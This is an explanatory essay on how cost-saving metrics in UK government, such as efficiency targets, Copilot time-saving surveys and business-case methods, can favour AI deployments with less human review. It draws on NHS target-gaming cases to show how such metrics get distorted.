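# How cost-saving metrics shape which AI systems survive, and how to measure deployments so that human oversight survives too

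## Savings metrics, oversight and selection

A savings metric is a figure for money or staff time saved that an organisation uses to judge a system, a team or a supplier. Organisations judge many artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way. In the Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025), Britain's housing ministry expects AI to save its staff about 500,000 hours a year on note-taking, simple error checks and other routine tasks, and the energy department expects AI to free staff time worth £19m a year. The £19m is time freed for other work. Other savings are cash-releasing, meaning they let a finance team cut a budget.

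These figures matter for safety because they may affect oversight, which is people's practical ability to check, correct, contest and stop what a system does. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide claims. Having a caseworker review the system's output before a decision takes effect helps only if the caseworker has the authority and time to override it. The office also needs records that a person can follow later, showing what the claimant submitted, what the system produced and who changed it. Claimants need a way to appeal to a person. The office must also be able to switch the system off, or reverse a batch of its decisions, without stopping payments.

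All of this costs money, mostly in salaries. The ability to switch the system off is easy to underrate because it depends on keeping people who can still do the work by hand, and they look idle on a staffing sheet while the system runs. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how this ability decays. Once a system sits in the middle of a workflow, managers cut staff, procedures for odd cases fall out of use, and going back gets more expensive, even if everyone meant the original decision to be provisional. An oversight-preserving design is a system built and staffed so that people keep real control over it as its use grows.

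### Selection and tuning

A savings metric can reduce oversight through selection or tuning. Selection means keeping, copying or dropping whole systems according to the metric. Tuning means adjusting one system's settings, staffing or training to raise its score on the metric.

Suppose ten councils each run their own system for deciding claims. In five councils a person checks every case, and in the other five a person checks one case in five. The average review share (the fraction of cases that a person examines before the decision takes effect) is therefore 60%. At renewal, the lightly reviewed systems show bigger savings, so councils renew four of them and only two of the fully reviewed ones. The average review share among the six remaining systems is now 47%, although no council has changed the share of cases it checks. Tuning could produce a similar fall within a single council if a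 manager told staff to check half the cases instead of all of them.

Tuning leaves a record, such as a dated change request with somebody's name on it, but selection may not, since every surviving system works exactly as its designers intended.

A measure can affect a system at several points in its life, starting with approval. The British government announced the Office for Value for Money in 2024 to look for efficiencies. In its *10 Year Efficiency Projections* (2025), the Office says it expects published forecasts to give the Treasury "a stronger incentive to fund" programmes that pay off slowly. The forecasts count gains to the public sector and leave out wider benefits such as people's wellbeing. In one trial case, HMRC, the tax authority, plans to put £605m into digital customer services and expects £678m of gains over ten years, a net gain of £73m. The Treasury had already funded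 that programme, so its funding did not depend on the forecast. But a future proposal with the same margin would show a net loss if its designers added review staff costing £8m a year.

Savings metrics can affect which systems survive at purchase, during tuning once the system is running, at renewal, and when the supplier chooses what to build next. At purchase, a buyer who scores bids on projected savings will tend to mark down the bid that includes more reviewers. The supplier is outside the buying organisation, but if it loses two tenders with a well-staffed appeals desk in the price and wins another without one, it will conclude that leaving the desk out helps it win contracts.

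### The claim

If a savings metric includes the cost of oversight but not the harm that oversight prevents, systems with less oversight score better. If organisations keep and copy the systems that score better, systems with less oversight spread, even if nobody intends it.

A little algebra shows when the first half holds. Let *k* be the cost of reviewing one case, *e* the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *q* the catch rate (the fraction of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct) and *h* the full cost of a wrong decision to everyone it touches. Let *s* be the counted share, the fraction of that cost which appears in the savings metric. Then:

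- review is worth its cost when *e* × *q* × *h* is greater than *k*;
- review improves the savings metric only when *s* × *e* × *q* × *h* is greater than *k*.

A savings metric that counts only part of the harm from errors can make worthwhile review look wasteful. Suppose review costs £4 a case, the system gets 2% of cases wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and a wrong decision costs £1,000 in total. Each review then prevents £10 of harm on average, more than its £4 cost. If the metric counts only a fifth of the harm, though, it shows a benefit of just £2. An office with 100,000 cases that abolishes review will report £200,000 of extra savings while leaving the public £600,000 worse off. Review would look worthwhile only if the metric counted more than 40% of the harm.

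So the conclusion is conditional and depends mostly on the counted share, which will often differ by type of error. If the office wrongly pays a claim, the money comes out of public funds, but if it wrongly refuses one, the claimant bears the cost, and the office may bear little of it unless the claimant appeals.

The closest published argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They model the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it takes human time. Automation is safe where both costs are low. They argue that where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the gain and spreads the risk over everyone else. They point out that the first AI products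 to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. They don't regard the bad outcome as inevitable, and their remedies include liability rules that make deployers pay for the harm they cause. In the terms used here, such rules raise the counted share.

The firms choose to skip verification because it is profitable, but selection can reduce verification without anyone choosing to. A procurement officer who cares a great deal about claimants can still rank bids by savings, and that ranking will favor systems that spend less on verification.

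Shu and Wei's model is closer to tuning. An institution minimises the combined cost of human review, AI and delay, so it cuts review from routine tasks and then from less routine ones, in steps that each look reasonable. The model's assumptions nearly guarantee this result, because review enters the formula as an expense, while the harm from unreviewed errors enters, if at all, through unspecified "service constraints". The model therefore illustrates the claim but does little to support it, and Shu and Wei accept that their propositions still need calibrating against real sectors. Catalini and colleagues' argument is also theoretical.

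### How far the evolutionary comparison goes

Richard Lewontin's 1970 biology paper *The Units of Selection* says natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variants differ in how well they survive or reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents. Similar conditions apply to AI systems selected for savings. The systems must differ in how much oversight they have, so a law that imposed the same review on every supplier would leave little variation to select from. Their survival must depend on the savings metric, which it won't if ministers keep systems to protect reputations or scrap them after scandals. And someone must copy the systems that survive, as when one council buys what its neighbour bought. If any of these conditions is missing, selection on savings can't reduce oversight across the field, though tuning still can.

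The comparison with natural selection fails in several ways. Suppliers can remove oversight because they expect buyers to reward its removal, long before any product has failed in the market. Copying is also imprecise, because oversight depends largely on staff, and a council can buy its neighbour's software without copying its staffing decisions. There are often only a few dozen systems, which come up for renewal every few years, so luck can outweigh a modest difference in savings. Most important, people choose the measure, so a finance ministry can change what is rewarded by rewriting its definition of a saving.

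### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two older ideas about measurement come up often in this area. The first is Goodhart's law, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated it in a 1975 paper called *Problems of Monetary Management*. Officials had found a seemingly stable statistical relationship between money, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down in the early 1970s when they tried to use it to guide policy. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the law more briefly, writing that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

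The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, contractors running a teaching scheme in Texarkana earned their fees from gains in pupils' test scores, and they taught the children the answers to items on the test.

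Goodhart's law concerns a correlation, in this case between savings and quality. Before anyone buys AI for its savings, a system that saves money may well be a good one, since competent design tends to produce both. Once savings decide the purchase, suppliers can also achieve them by cutting reviewers, so savings become a poorer guide to quality. Campbell's law adds that the work itself changes for the worse. The selection claim is slightly different from both laws. Texarkana involved target gaming, where people improve the reported figure without improving what it stands for, but in the example of the ten councils, review would decline even if every reported saving were genuine.

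### The case for savings metrics

The case for savings metrics is still strong. Without a savings test, the decision about which AI systems to keep depends on the supplier's demonstration, the project sponsor's enthusiasm, or inertia, and a system that helps nobody can last for years. A savings test at least requires evidence that the system is worth keeping, in a unit that an outsider can check.

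Money is also short, so what an office spends on checking reduces what it can spend on treatment or teaching. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) cites an official forecast that the United Kingdom will pay an average of £14bn a year more in debt interest than the previous spring's forecast implied. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, says in its analysis of the government's productivity plans that higher productivity allows some mixture of better services, lower taxes and less borrowing.

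The value of review also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If those at the benefits office caught one error in ten instead of one in two, each £4 review would prevent only £2 of harm. Even with all the harm counted, the public would be better off if the office abolished the reviews. Useless review may be worse than waste, since it delays correct decisions and lets everyone believe that someone is in control. Shu and Wei, who criticise efficiency pressure, concede that people who merely approve a machine's proposals under time pressure don't retain real authority over it. A manager who has to justify each reviewer's salary has a reason to find out whether the reviewers catch errors.

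Defenders can add that the official rules already cover this problem. Under HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework*, a saving must not harm performance or outcomes, and must not push unplanned costs onto other parts of government. These conditions would close much of the gap between the metric and the full cost, as long as someone notices the harm.

This defence holds for many systems. It fails where review is worth having and the metric leaves out most of what the review prevents. A manager can't distinguish the two cases from a savings figure alone, because an office may report the same saving whether it drops a useless review or a valuable one.

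### Britain's efficiency targets

In June 2025, British government departments set out plans for annual efficiency gains of almost £14bn by 2028-29, about 4% of planned day-to-day budgets. About £9bn of that is to come from the National Health Service, which will keep the money for reinvestment. HMRC has the highest target relative to its size, at 13.1%. The *Departmental Efficiency Plans* list digital technology and AI as one of three common sources of savings, along with workforce changes and office space. The government also expects every department to make gains of at least 1% in all future years.

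Ministers have cited AI to make such targets sound feasible. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said in March 2025 that a 15% cut in civil service running costs was "more than possible because of advances in technology and AI", Computing reported in *AI and technology tasked with cutting civil service costs by 15%*. In October 2026, her successor, John Healey, announced a review of productivity and AI in the health service as part of a "digital overhaul" meant to reduce spending, according to Pye (2026) in *Budget 2026*.

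Many of the uses departments describe are clerical, such as drafting, summarising and answering calls, and a missed error there will usually do little harm. Others come closer to decisions about people, and a low counted share could do damage there. The environment department expects £7m a year from AI and automation in registration, licensing and approvals, and the justice ministry wants AI to "enhance decision-making" as well as to take over repetitive administration.

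The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that if the government achieves only half of its planned productivity gains, it will need another £9bn in 2028-29 to provide the services it has promised. The institute thinks the gains from AI could be large but are highly uncertain. It also warns that closing or merging public bodies to save on administration could remove checks on the quality of services.

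AI has not obviously produced much of the savings so far. In HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), departments reported £16bn of efficiencies and other savings for 2025-26, of which £9.2bn met the official definition of efficiencies. Technology and digital transformation appears to be the smallest category of efficiency, at £366m, or 4%. That figure may understate technology's contribution, since redesigned digital services count under a different heading and another £2.4bn has no breakdown by category. From 2026-27, large departments will have to report their performance against efficiency targets in their annual accounts, which gives their managers a new reason to care about the savings they report.

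## Counting the saving

Most of these savings start as estimates in a business case, the document a team writes to win funding for a project. The British government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) sets out how to estimate what a digital or AI project will save before anyone approves it. The *Government Efficiency Framework*, which HM Treasury updated in November 2025, defines the savings a department may report once the project is under way.

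### From minutes to pounds

Under the benefits framework, a team lists the jobs an AI tool will affect and the tasks within them that it could speed up or take over. The team then estimates how long staff spend on those tasks and multiplies the time saved by average pay. Suppose a tool saves each of 200 caseworkers half an hour a day over 220 working days, and an hour of their time costs £20. The business case will show a saving of £440,000 a year.

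The office still pays 200 salaries, though, so its budget hasn't changed. The saved hours add up to about 13 full-time posts, but they are half-hours spread across 200 people. The Treasury therefore puts such savings in a separate category from cash-releasing ones. In its example, ten staff who handle 100 queries an hour get a new IT system and can now handle 150. The department can keep all ten and answer more queries, or employ fewer people and still answer 100. The Treasury calls the difference between the two kinds of saving a matter of choice, which is fair if another 50 people an hour are waiting for an answer. If there is no queue and nobody leaves, the department records a saving but answers no more queries and spends no less.

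A finance team can check a cash-releasing saving more easily than freed staff time, because spending falls. But cash-releasing savings are more dangerous for oversight, since the cash often comes from the salaries of people who could have checked the system's work, whereas freeing up time keeps those people on staff.

Savings of either kind must recur every year, and departments must calculate them "net of costs and disbenefits", according to the *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide* (2025). A department that replaces an IT system to reduce staff numbers has to deduct the cost of buying and running the new system. By the same logic, a department that uses an AI system should deduct the pay of anyone it needs to check the output.

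### The 26 minutes

The benefits framework's main evidence on time savings is a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 government employees who received licences for the last three months of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year. At average civil service pay, 13 days is worth about £2,000 a person.

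The 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. Respondents chose a range for their average daily saving, and the analysts took the middle of each range, counting everyone in the top one as saving an hour. The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so the survey could not record lost time. Someone who lost 20 minutes a day correcting Copilot's mistakes had to give the same answer as someone who neither saved nor lost time. In *Measuring up*, an article on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2026) criticises surveys of this design and adds that people are known to be poor at estimating how they use their time.

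The people who answered were also more active users than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. Yet the benefits framework equates the saving to giving 1,130 people a full year back. That figure matches a saving of 13 days for each of the 20,000 licence holders, with a working year of 230 days. If the people who didn't answer the survey saved nothing, the figure would be about 400 people.

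The Government Digital Service acknowledges that the savings are self-reported and that the trial could not establish how people spent the time.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations in the trial, examined the saving more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries. Its analysts counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person didn't use what Copilot produced, or had taken on the task only because they had Copilot. After these deductions, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour, while the saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

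The two deductions, weighted by how often each task appears in the diaries, remove more than half of the reported saving. The second deduction is strict, because a new task may still be worth doing. Even so, the remaining saving is about two hours a week for each person who kept a diary, or roughly 24 minutes a day. This is close to the other evaluation's 26 minutes, so the two evaluations broadly agree on how much time users believed they were saving.

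The department's evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity, though it collected little data on the question, which was not one of its main aims. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the people who had it. Some users said they used the time for more strategic work, and others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk.

The evaluators also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They also made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. On spreadsheet analysis they were slower and less accurate, although people had reported savings on data analysis in their diaries. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and the two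 groups may have differed in skill. But a business case based only on time saved would count the slides as a gain despite their lower accuracy.

Other surveys give lower figures. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day among 3,549 central office staff at the Department for Work and Pensions. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, that evaluation compared users with non-users, but it had no measurements from before the trial and the department had not assigned licences at random. In the annual survey of civil servants, 27% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. A saving of 26 minutes a day would be more than two hours a week, though the annual survey isn't limited to people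 with Copilot licences.

A randomised trial would deal with several of these problems, because chance would decide who got the tool and someone other than the user would time the work. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, has adopted this method to measure how much AI helps people with simulated office tasks. But simulated tasks won't show what staff do with the time they save, and a department needs to know that before it can count the time as a benefit.

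### When a language model does the estimating

The benefits framework puts the potential saving from AI across the whole civil service at £6.3bn a year, made up of £1.1bn in cost reductions and £5.2bn in productivity gains. These figures are estimates made without timing any work. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. They gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly 200,000 job adverts and had it list the tasks in each and score every task from 0 to 1 for exposure to AI. They counted tasks scoring 0.7 or more as work that AI could take over. The potential saving is the share of the week those tasks fill, multiplied by the salary. Where the tasks fill enough of a job, the whole salary counts as a potential cost reduction.

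Adverts don't list how long tasks take, so Ledingham and colleagues assumed a 37-hour week in which each task takes three-quarters as long as the one listed before it. Their example is a visa job with six tasks. The first two, processing visit visas and running a remote printing operation, score 0.8 and 0.9, and the other four score too low to count. The first two fill 53% of the week under the three-quarters assumption, but would fill 33% if all six took equal time. On a salary of £30,000, the potential saving is therefore £16,000 or £10,000, depending on which assumption is used. The researchers had some grounds for theirs, since hiring managers told them that important tasks tend to come first. In other jobs, the assumption lowers the estimate.

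A task that scores 0.8 counts as if AI did all of it, with no time for checking, but a task that scores 0.6 counts as if AI did none of it, so the errors partly offset each other.

Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the institute, an independent research body, considers it circular to ask AI systems to judge what AI systems can do. The choice of model also matters. Ledingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which three leading models, given identical instructions, differed by a factor of 3.6 in their average scores. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, they averaged the judgments of eight models and now value the exposed work at £7.5bn, about 36% of the salary bill. They state that this is not a forecast of realised savings.

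Multiplying time saved by pay can overstate the saving if it leaves out the time spent checking AI output. For the revised paper, the researchers also had a language model redesign 10,000 civil service jobs around AI. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, but assurance, which is largely checking AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. On those figures, checking would use up all the time saved on administration. No department has tried the model's proposals, but they are at least more realistic than a calculation that leaves out checking.

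Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors. The benefits framework describes the £5.2bn as "equating to 5.2m working hours", which is £1,000 an hour, or about £1.9m a year for a full-time official. According to the same document, £1.1bn is 5.3% of the salary bill, so the total is about £21bn. Ledingham and colleagues count 516,150 full-time posts, which at 37 hours a week is about 990 million paid hours a year. The average salary cost is therefore roughly £21 an hour. At that rate, £5.2bn would pay for about 250 million hours, nearly fifty times the 5.2 million stated.

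The most likely explanation is that the 5.2 million hours are weekly. The workforce is paid for about 19 million hours a week, and 5.2 million is 27% of that, close to the 25% of the salary bill that £5.2bn represents. If so, the £5.2bn is consistent with the method and only the words "a week" are missing. But an analyst who took the hours from the framework as an annual figure and priced them at £21 each would conclude that AI could save the civil service £109m a year.

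Errors like this can spread because the Government Digital Service has published its method as a "plug and play" tool for departments to run on their own job descriptions. In a May 2026 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that such tools amplify the effects of single studies (reported in Markson, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, 2026). The same month, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, cited potential gains of up to £45bn a year from digital reform (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026).

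Parker also says that the studies rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology, that researchers seldom follow up pilots, and that AI companies shape much of the research. Most studies measure time or money saved but not whether the service improved. The same is true of the case studies in the benefits framework. Telford and Wrekin Council's chatbot cut calls by 35%, for instance, but the framework doesn't give the number of people who got a correct answer, and calls would also fall if people gave up.

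The institute wants researchers to publish ranges, check self-reports against observation, and track error rates alongside time. It has not shown that the true savings are small. In its research on transcription tools, social workers thought AI could improve the speed and quality of their work, though some managers hinted that they might use the saved time to raise caseloads. A department that chooses its best-looking pilot to expand will overestimate the savings further.

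### Where wrong decisions go

The benefits framework lists a lower rate of wrong decisions as a possible benefit of AI, but warns that the reduction "isn't guaranteed" and that automated tools may sometimes increase wrong decisions. Its two formulas subtract the number of wrong decisions after automation from the number before. One multiplies the difference by the cost of reprocessing a case, and the other by the average effect on the person concerned. If errors rise, both results are negative, which correctly counts the increase as a loss.

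The formulas belong to a list of benefits, and the framework does not expect every project to use the whole list. This is a problem because a team has good reason to include this benefit if its tool makes fewer mistakes but little reason if it makes more, and nothing in the table requires it to. Both formulas also need a baseline, which an office lacks if it never checked its caseworkers' decisions.

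The cost of appeals can also be left out. The framework's method for costing a transaction, written for services moving online, includes caseworkers, software and call-centre staff but excludes appeals. In its worked example, a service with 100,000 users moves half of its telephone and postal users online and saves £115,000. If the new online form confused people and an extra 2% of the 20,000 who moved appealed, at £300 an appeal, the appeals would cost £120,000. That is more than the saving, but the calculation would still show £115,000 saved. The exclusion may be meant to keep figures comparable between services. The method was not written for AI, but a team costing an automated decision system could easily borrow it.

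The Treasury's framework is stricter because it forbids pushing costs onto other parts of government. A department that gets its business rates reduced can't count the saving as an efficiency, because local tax revenue falls by the same amount. But the rule covers only costs to the department itself, other departments and local government, not the costs to a claimant who borrows to pay the rent after a wrongful refusal.

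The claimant's loss could still count as harm to outcomes, which the Treasury forbids. However, the framework ties that condition to the strategic priorities in the department's delivery plan, so the protection depends on whether the plan mentions accurate decisions. Putting a price on the loss wouldn't help either, because the Treasury calls a benefit "monetisable" only if it affects a department's spending. Quicker roadworks may be worth a good deal to local businesses, but the framework classes that value as non-monetisable and leaves it to other guidance. It would presumably treat a claimant's £300 the same way. Departments are still supposed to evaluate such effects, but separately from the efficiency figure.

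The Treasury's examples of efficiencies include Scout, an AI tool that helps independent reviewers of major government projects analyse documents and has cut review time by about half. If the reviewers still find as many problems as before, Scout has made oversight more efficient, but the time figure doesn't measure whether they do.

Business cases do include a correction for optimism bias. Under the benefits framework, a team without good data from similar projects starts by cutting a digital project's expected benefits by 54% and raising its costs by 200%. A project with £1m of benefits and £200,000 of costs then shows a loss of £140,000. The adjustments shrink as the team shows that it has managed the risks. In the framework's example they end up at 7% and 28.6%, which would turn the loss into a gain of about £673,000. Because the adjustments are percentages of the figures entered, they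 can correct an underestimated cost but not one that nobody has entered.

### Two systems for one office

An invented example shows how much these omissions can matter. An office makes 100,000 decisions a year at £12 each and gets 2% of them wrong. It is choosing between two AI systems:

- System A costs £1 a case, has no human review and gets 4% of cases wrong.
- System B also costs £1 a case, but staff review 25,000 cases at £8 each, and it gets 1.5% wrong.

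Each wrong decision costs another public budget £60 and the person concerned £300. The office now spends £1.2m a year. System A would cost £100,000 and System B £300,000. System A would make 2,000 more mistakes a year than the office makes now, and System B would make 500 fewer.

| Costs counted | System A saves | System B saves |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs only | £1.10m | £0.90m |
| Running costs and the £60 | £0.98m | £0.93m |
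| Running costs and the full £360 | £0.38m | £1.08m |

System A saves more than System B when the metric counts only running costs, and also when it counts all costs to the public sector, which is roughly what the Treasury's rules on costs cover. When claimants' losses are included too, System B saves nearly three times as much as System A.

System B costs £200,000 more to run and makes 2,500 fewer mistakes, so avoiding each mistake costs £80. System B is the better choice if the average mistake costs more than that in total. Each mistake already costs another budget £60, so the average harm to the claimant only has to be more than £20. This is easier to establish than an exact figure of £300.

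If System B runs on the same software as System A, however, its advantage depends on its reviewers checking the cases that are more likely to contain errors. A random quarter of the cases would contain only 1,000 of the 4,000 errors, and reviewers who caught half of those would leave 3,500. With all £360 counted, System B would then save £0.36m and System A £0.38m, so full counting doesn't always favour the system with more review.

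### The counted-share rule

An office can usually choose how much to review, as well as whether to review at all. Let *h* be the number of cases that people review, *c*(*h*) the cost of reviewing them, *e*(*h*) the number of wrong decisions that remain, *k* the full cost of a wrong decision and *m* the counted share. (The letters *h* and *k* had other meanings in the earlier inequality.) The cost that appears in the metric is then

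*c*(*h*) + *m* × *k* × *e*(*h*).

This is lowest where a small change in *h* makes no difference, so its derivative is zero:

*c*′(*h*) = −*m* × *k* × *e*′(*h*).

The left side is the cost of reviewing one more case. The right side is the harm that one more review prevents, as far as the metric counts it. The minus sign is there because errors fall as review rises, so *e*′(*h*) is negative. Setting *m* to 1 gives the condition for the right amount of review for society as a whole, so a metric that counts all the harm favours that amount.

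When *m* is below 1, using the metric leads the office to review too few cases, unless no review was worth its cost. Sensible reviewers start with the most doubtful cases, so each further review prevents fewer errors than the last. If the metric counts only part of the benefit, the counted benefit falls below the cost of a review sooner, and the office stops too early.

To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose that errors at the office fall according to *e*(*h*) = 4,000 × exp(−*h*/25,000). With no review there are 4,000 errors, as in System A, and with 25,000 reviews there are about 1,470, close to System B. At £8 a review and £360 an error, the condition becomes

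8 = *m* × 360 × 0.16 × exp(−*h*/25,000),

which gives *h* = 25,000 × ln(7.2*m*). When the metric counts all the harm, the best choice is to review about 49,000 cases, which leaves some 560 errors. When it counts only the £60, *m* is one-sixth, and the best choice falls to about 4,600 cases, with more than 3,300 errors left. If *m* is below about 0.14, the metric favours no review at all. An office that followed the £60 metric would spend roughly £360,000 less on review than it should and cause an extra £1m of harm.

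The rule assumes that the office knows *e*(*h*), so the office has to find out how many wrong decisions remain after review. Errors that nobody discovers can't enter the metric, whatever price the office puts on them. The counted share can also exceed 1, for example when managers who fear a scandal treat each mistake as a catastrophe. The metric then favours too much review.

The counted share is higher for wrong payments than for wrong refusals, so a savings metric will also shift reviews towards claims the office might pay by mistake and away from claims it might wrongly refuse.

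## Recognising a gamed target

The office in the last example reported its savings honestly, though it left out some of the harm. But when managers' jobs or budgets depend on a figure, some will try to improve the figure instead of the service. England's National Health Service (NHS) is an unusually well-documented case, because the government ran it by published targets in the early 2000s while the rest of the United Kingdom did not.

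From 2001 the Department of Health ran a system that Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call "targets and terror". Each year the department rated every NHS trust (a body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service) from zero to three stars. The rating was based on about 50 measures, of which a few "key targets" mattered most. Three-star trusts got more freedom from central control, while zero-star trusts got hostile headlines. In the first year, six of the twelve chief executives at zero-rated hospitals lost their jobs.

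### Two hidden assumptions

Bevan and Hood argue that anyone who governs by targets makes two assumptions. One is that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole, which they call synecdoche, after the figure of speech. The other is that gaming is too rare or too mild to matter.

Synecdoche is a problem because good measures exist for only some of what people care about. Waiting time is close to a "dial" that an inspector can simply read. Death rates are more like "tin openers", because a high rate is a reason to investigate but may only mean that a hospital takes sicker patients. The NHS had no usable data on most clinical quality. A trust could therefore earn three stars while one of its departments gave very poor care, and a study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality. An office that uses AI to decide claims has the same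 problem. It can read its salary bill as a dial. The number of appeals is a tin opener, since a rise may mean worse decisions or better-informed claimants, and nobody has data on the wrong refusals that claimants never challenged.

Whether gaming matters depends on who runs the service. Some managers volunteer their failures, as St George's in London did when it suspended its heart transplants after a run of bad results. Others report honestly but don't draw attention to problems. A third group shares the government's aims but will game a target given a reason and an opportunity, and a very few manipulate data to hide something much worse. Targets can turn honest managers into gamers, because a trust that truthfully reports 70% looks worse than a neighbour that altered its records to show 76%. The ratings could also have selected for gaming, if honest chief executives lost their jobs while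 those who gamed the targets kept theirs.

Bevan and Hood cite studies in which 7% to 33% of organisations gamed their figures. They stress that nobody audited the data systematically, so the true share is unknown.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming familiar from Soviet planning. One is the ratchet effect, which occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's result, giving managers a reason to hold back. As one economist put it, a wise Soviet factory director fulfilled the plan by 105% but never by 125%. Bevan and Hood also cite research that found clear ratchet effects in the 1990s in NHS cost targets, which are closely related to savings targets.

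Suppose a licensing office has a savings target of £1m and discovers that AI could save it £1.6m. If the finance ministry will set next year's target 5% above whatever the office reports, the office has good reason to report £1.05m and keep the rest hidden. This gaming understates the saving, and it may even protect oversight if the office spends the hidden money on reviewers.

A target can get tougher every year without creating a ratchet. The maximum wait for planned hospital care in England fell in steps from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics. Every hospital faced the same limit, so a hospital that did well one year was not given a harder target than the others.

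Threshold effects come from pass marks, because a service just below the mark has a strong reason to reach it and one above it has little reason to improve further. The clearest statistical evidence comes from *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023). Under this standard, at least 92% of the patients on a hospital trust's waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. If trusts ignored the mark, the number scoring 91%, 92% and 93% would change smoothly. Instead, in every financial year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, trusts clustered at 92%, and the number of trusts dropped sharply just above it.

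The researchers tested for this by estimating the distribution of results separately on each side of the mark and measuring the gap where the two estimates meet. A gap as large as theirs would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The gap persisted after the NHS dropped its fines for missing the standard in 2017/18, but disappeared in 2020/21, when the pandemic cut the typical trust's score to 64% and hardly any trust was near 92%. So the absence of a spike is weak evidence of honest reporting if nobody can reach the mark.

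A spike at 92% doesn't show how trusts reached the target. Quinn and colleagues could not tell whether trusts had prioritised patients who were about to pass 18 weeks over those in greater need, or had manipulated the data. Real improvement can produce a spike too. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* (Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) studied payments to hospitals for vaccinating their staff against flu. Recorded uptake more than doubled, and trusts bunched at the payment target in all four years examined, but not before the payments began. Some of the increase may have been better reporting of vaccinations that were already happening.

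Some targets produce more bunching than others. Quinn, Bird and Lilford (2024) compared several cancer standards in *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* and found a particularly strong effect for the 62-day limit between referral and treatment. They suggest that this limit covered fewer patients, carried a larger penalty and gave hospitals several points at which to step in.

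Output distortion means hitting the target at the expense of something the target leaves out. In one NHS case, the eye department of a Bristol hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital may have reported every figure accurately. A savings metric that leaves out claimants' losses encourages the same behaviour.

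*Damned Targets?* (Talbot, 2009) quotes an account of the official investigation into Stafford hospital, which reported that managers had pursued targets to the detriment of patients. Investigators counted 400 excess deaths between 2005 and 2008 but could not say whether bad care had caused them all.

Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find an emergency patient a bed, so staff moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

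### How inspectors caught the ambulance services

Bevan and Hood also count false records as output distortion. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports the health inspectorate's finding that about a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times.

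Longer response times should become steadily rarer, without a jump at eight minutes. In some trusts, the number of recorded responses rose just before eight minutes and fell sharply just after. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it by a minute, and compared it with the number of calls recorded between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. One service had a spike at every whole minute because of poor record-keeping. Its staff were rounding many response times to the nearest minute.

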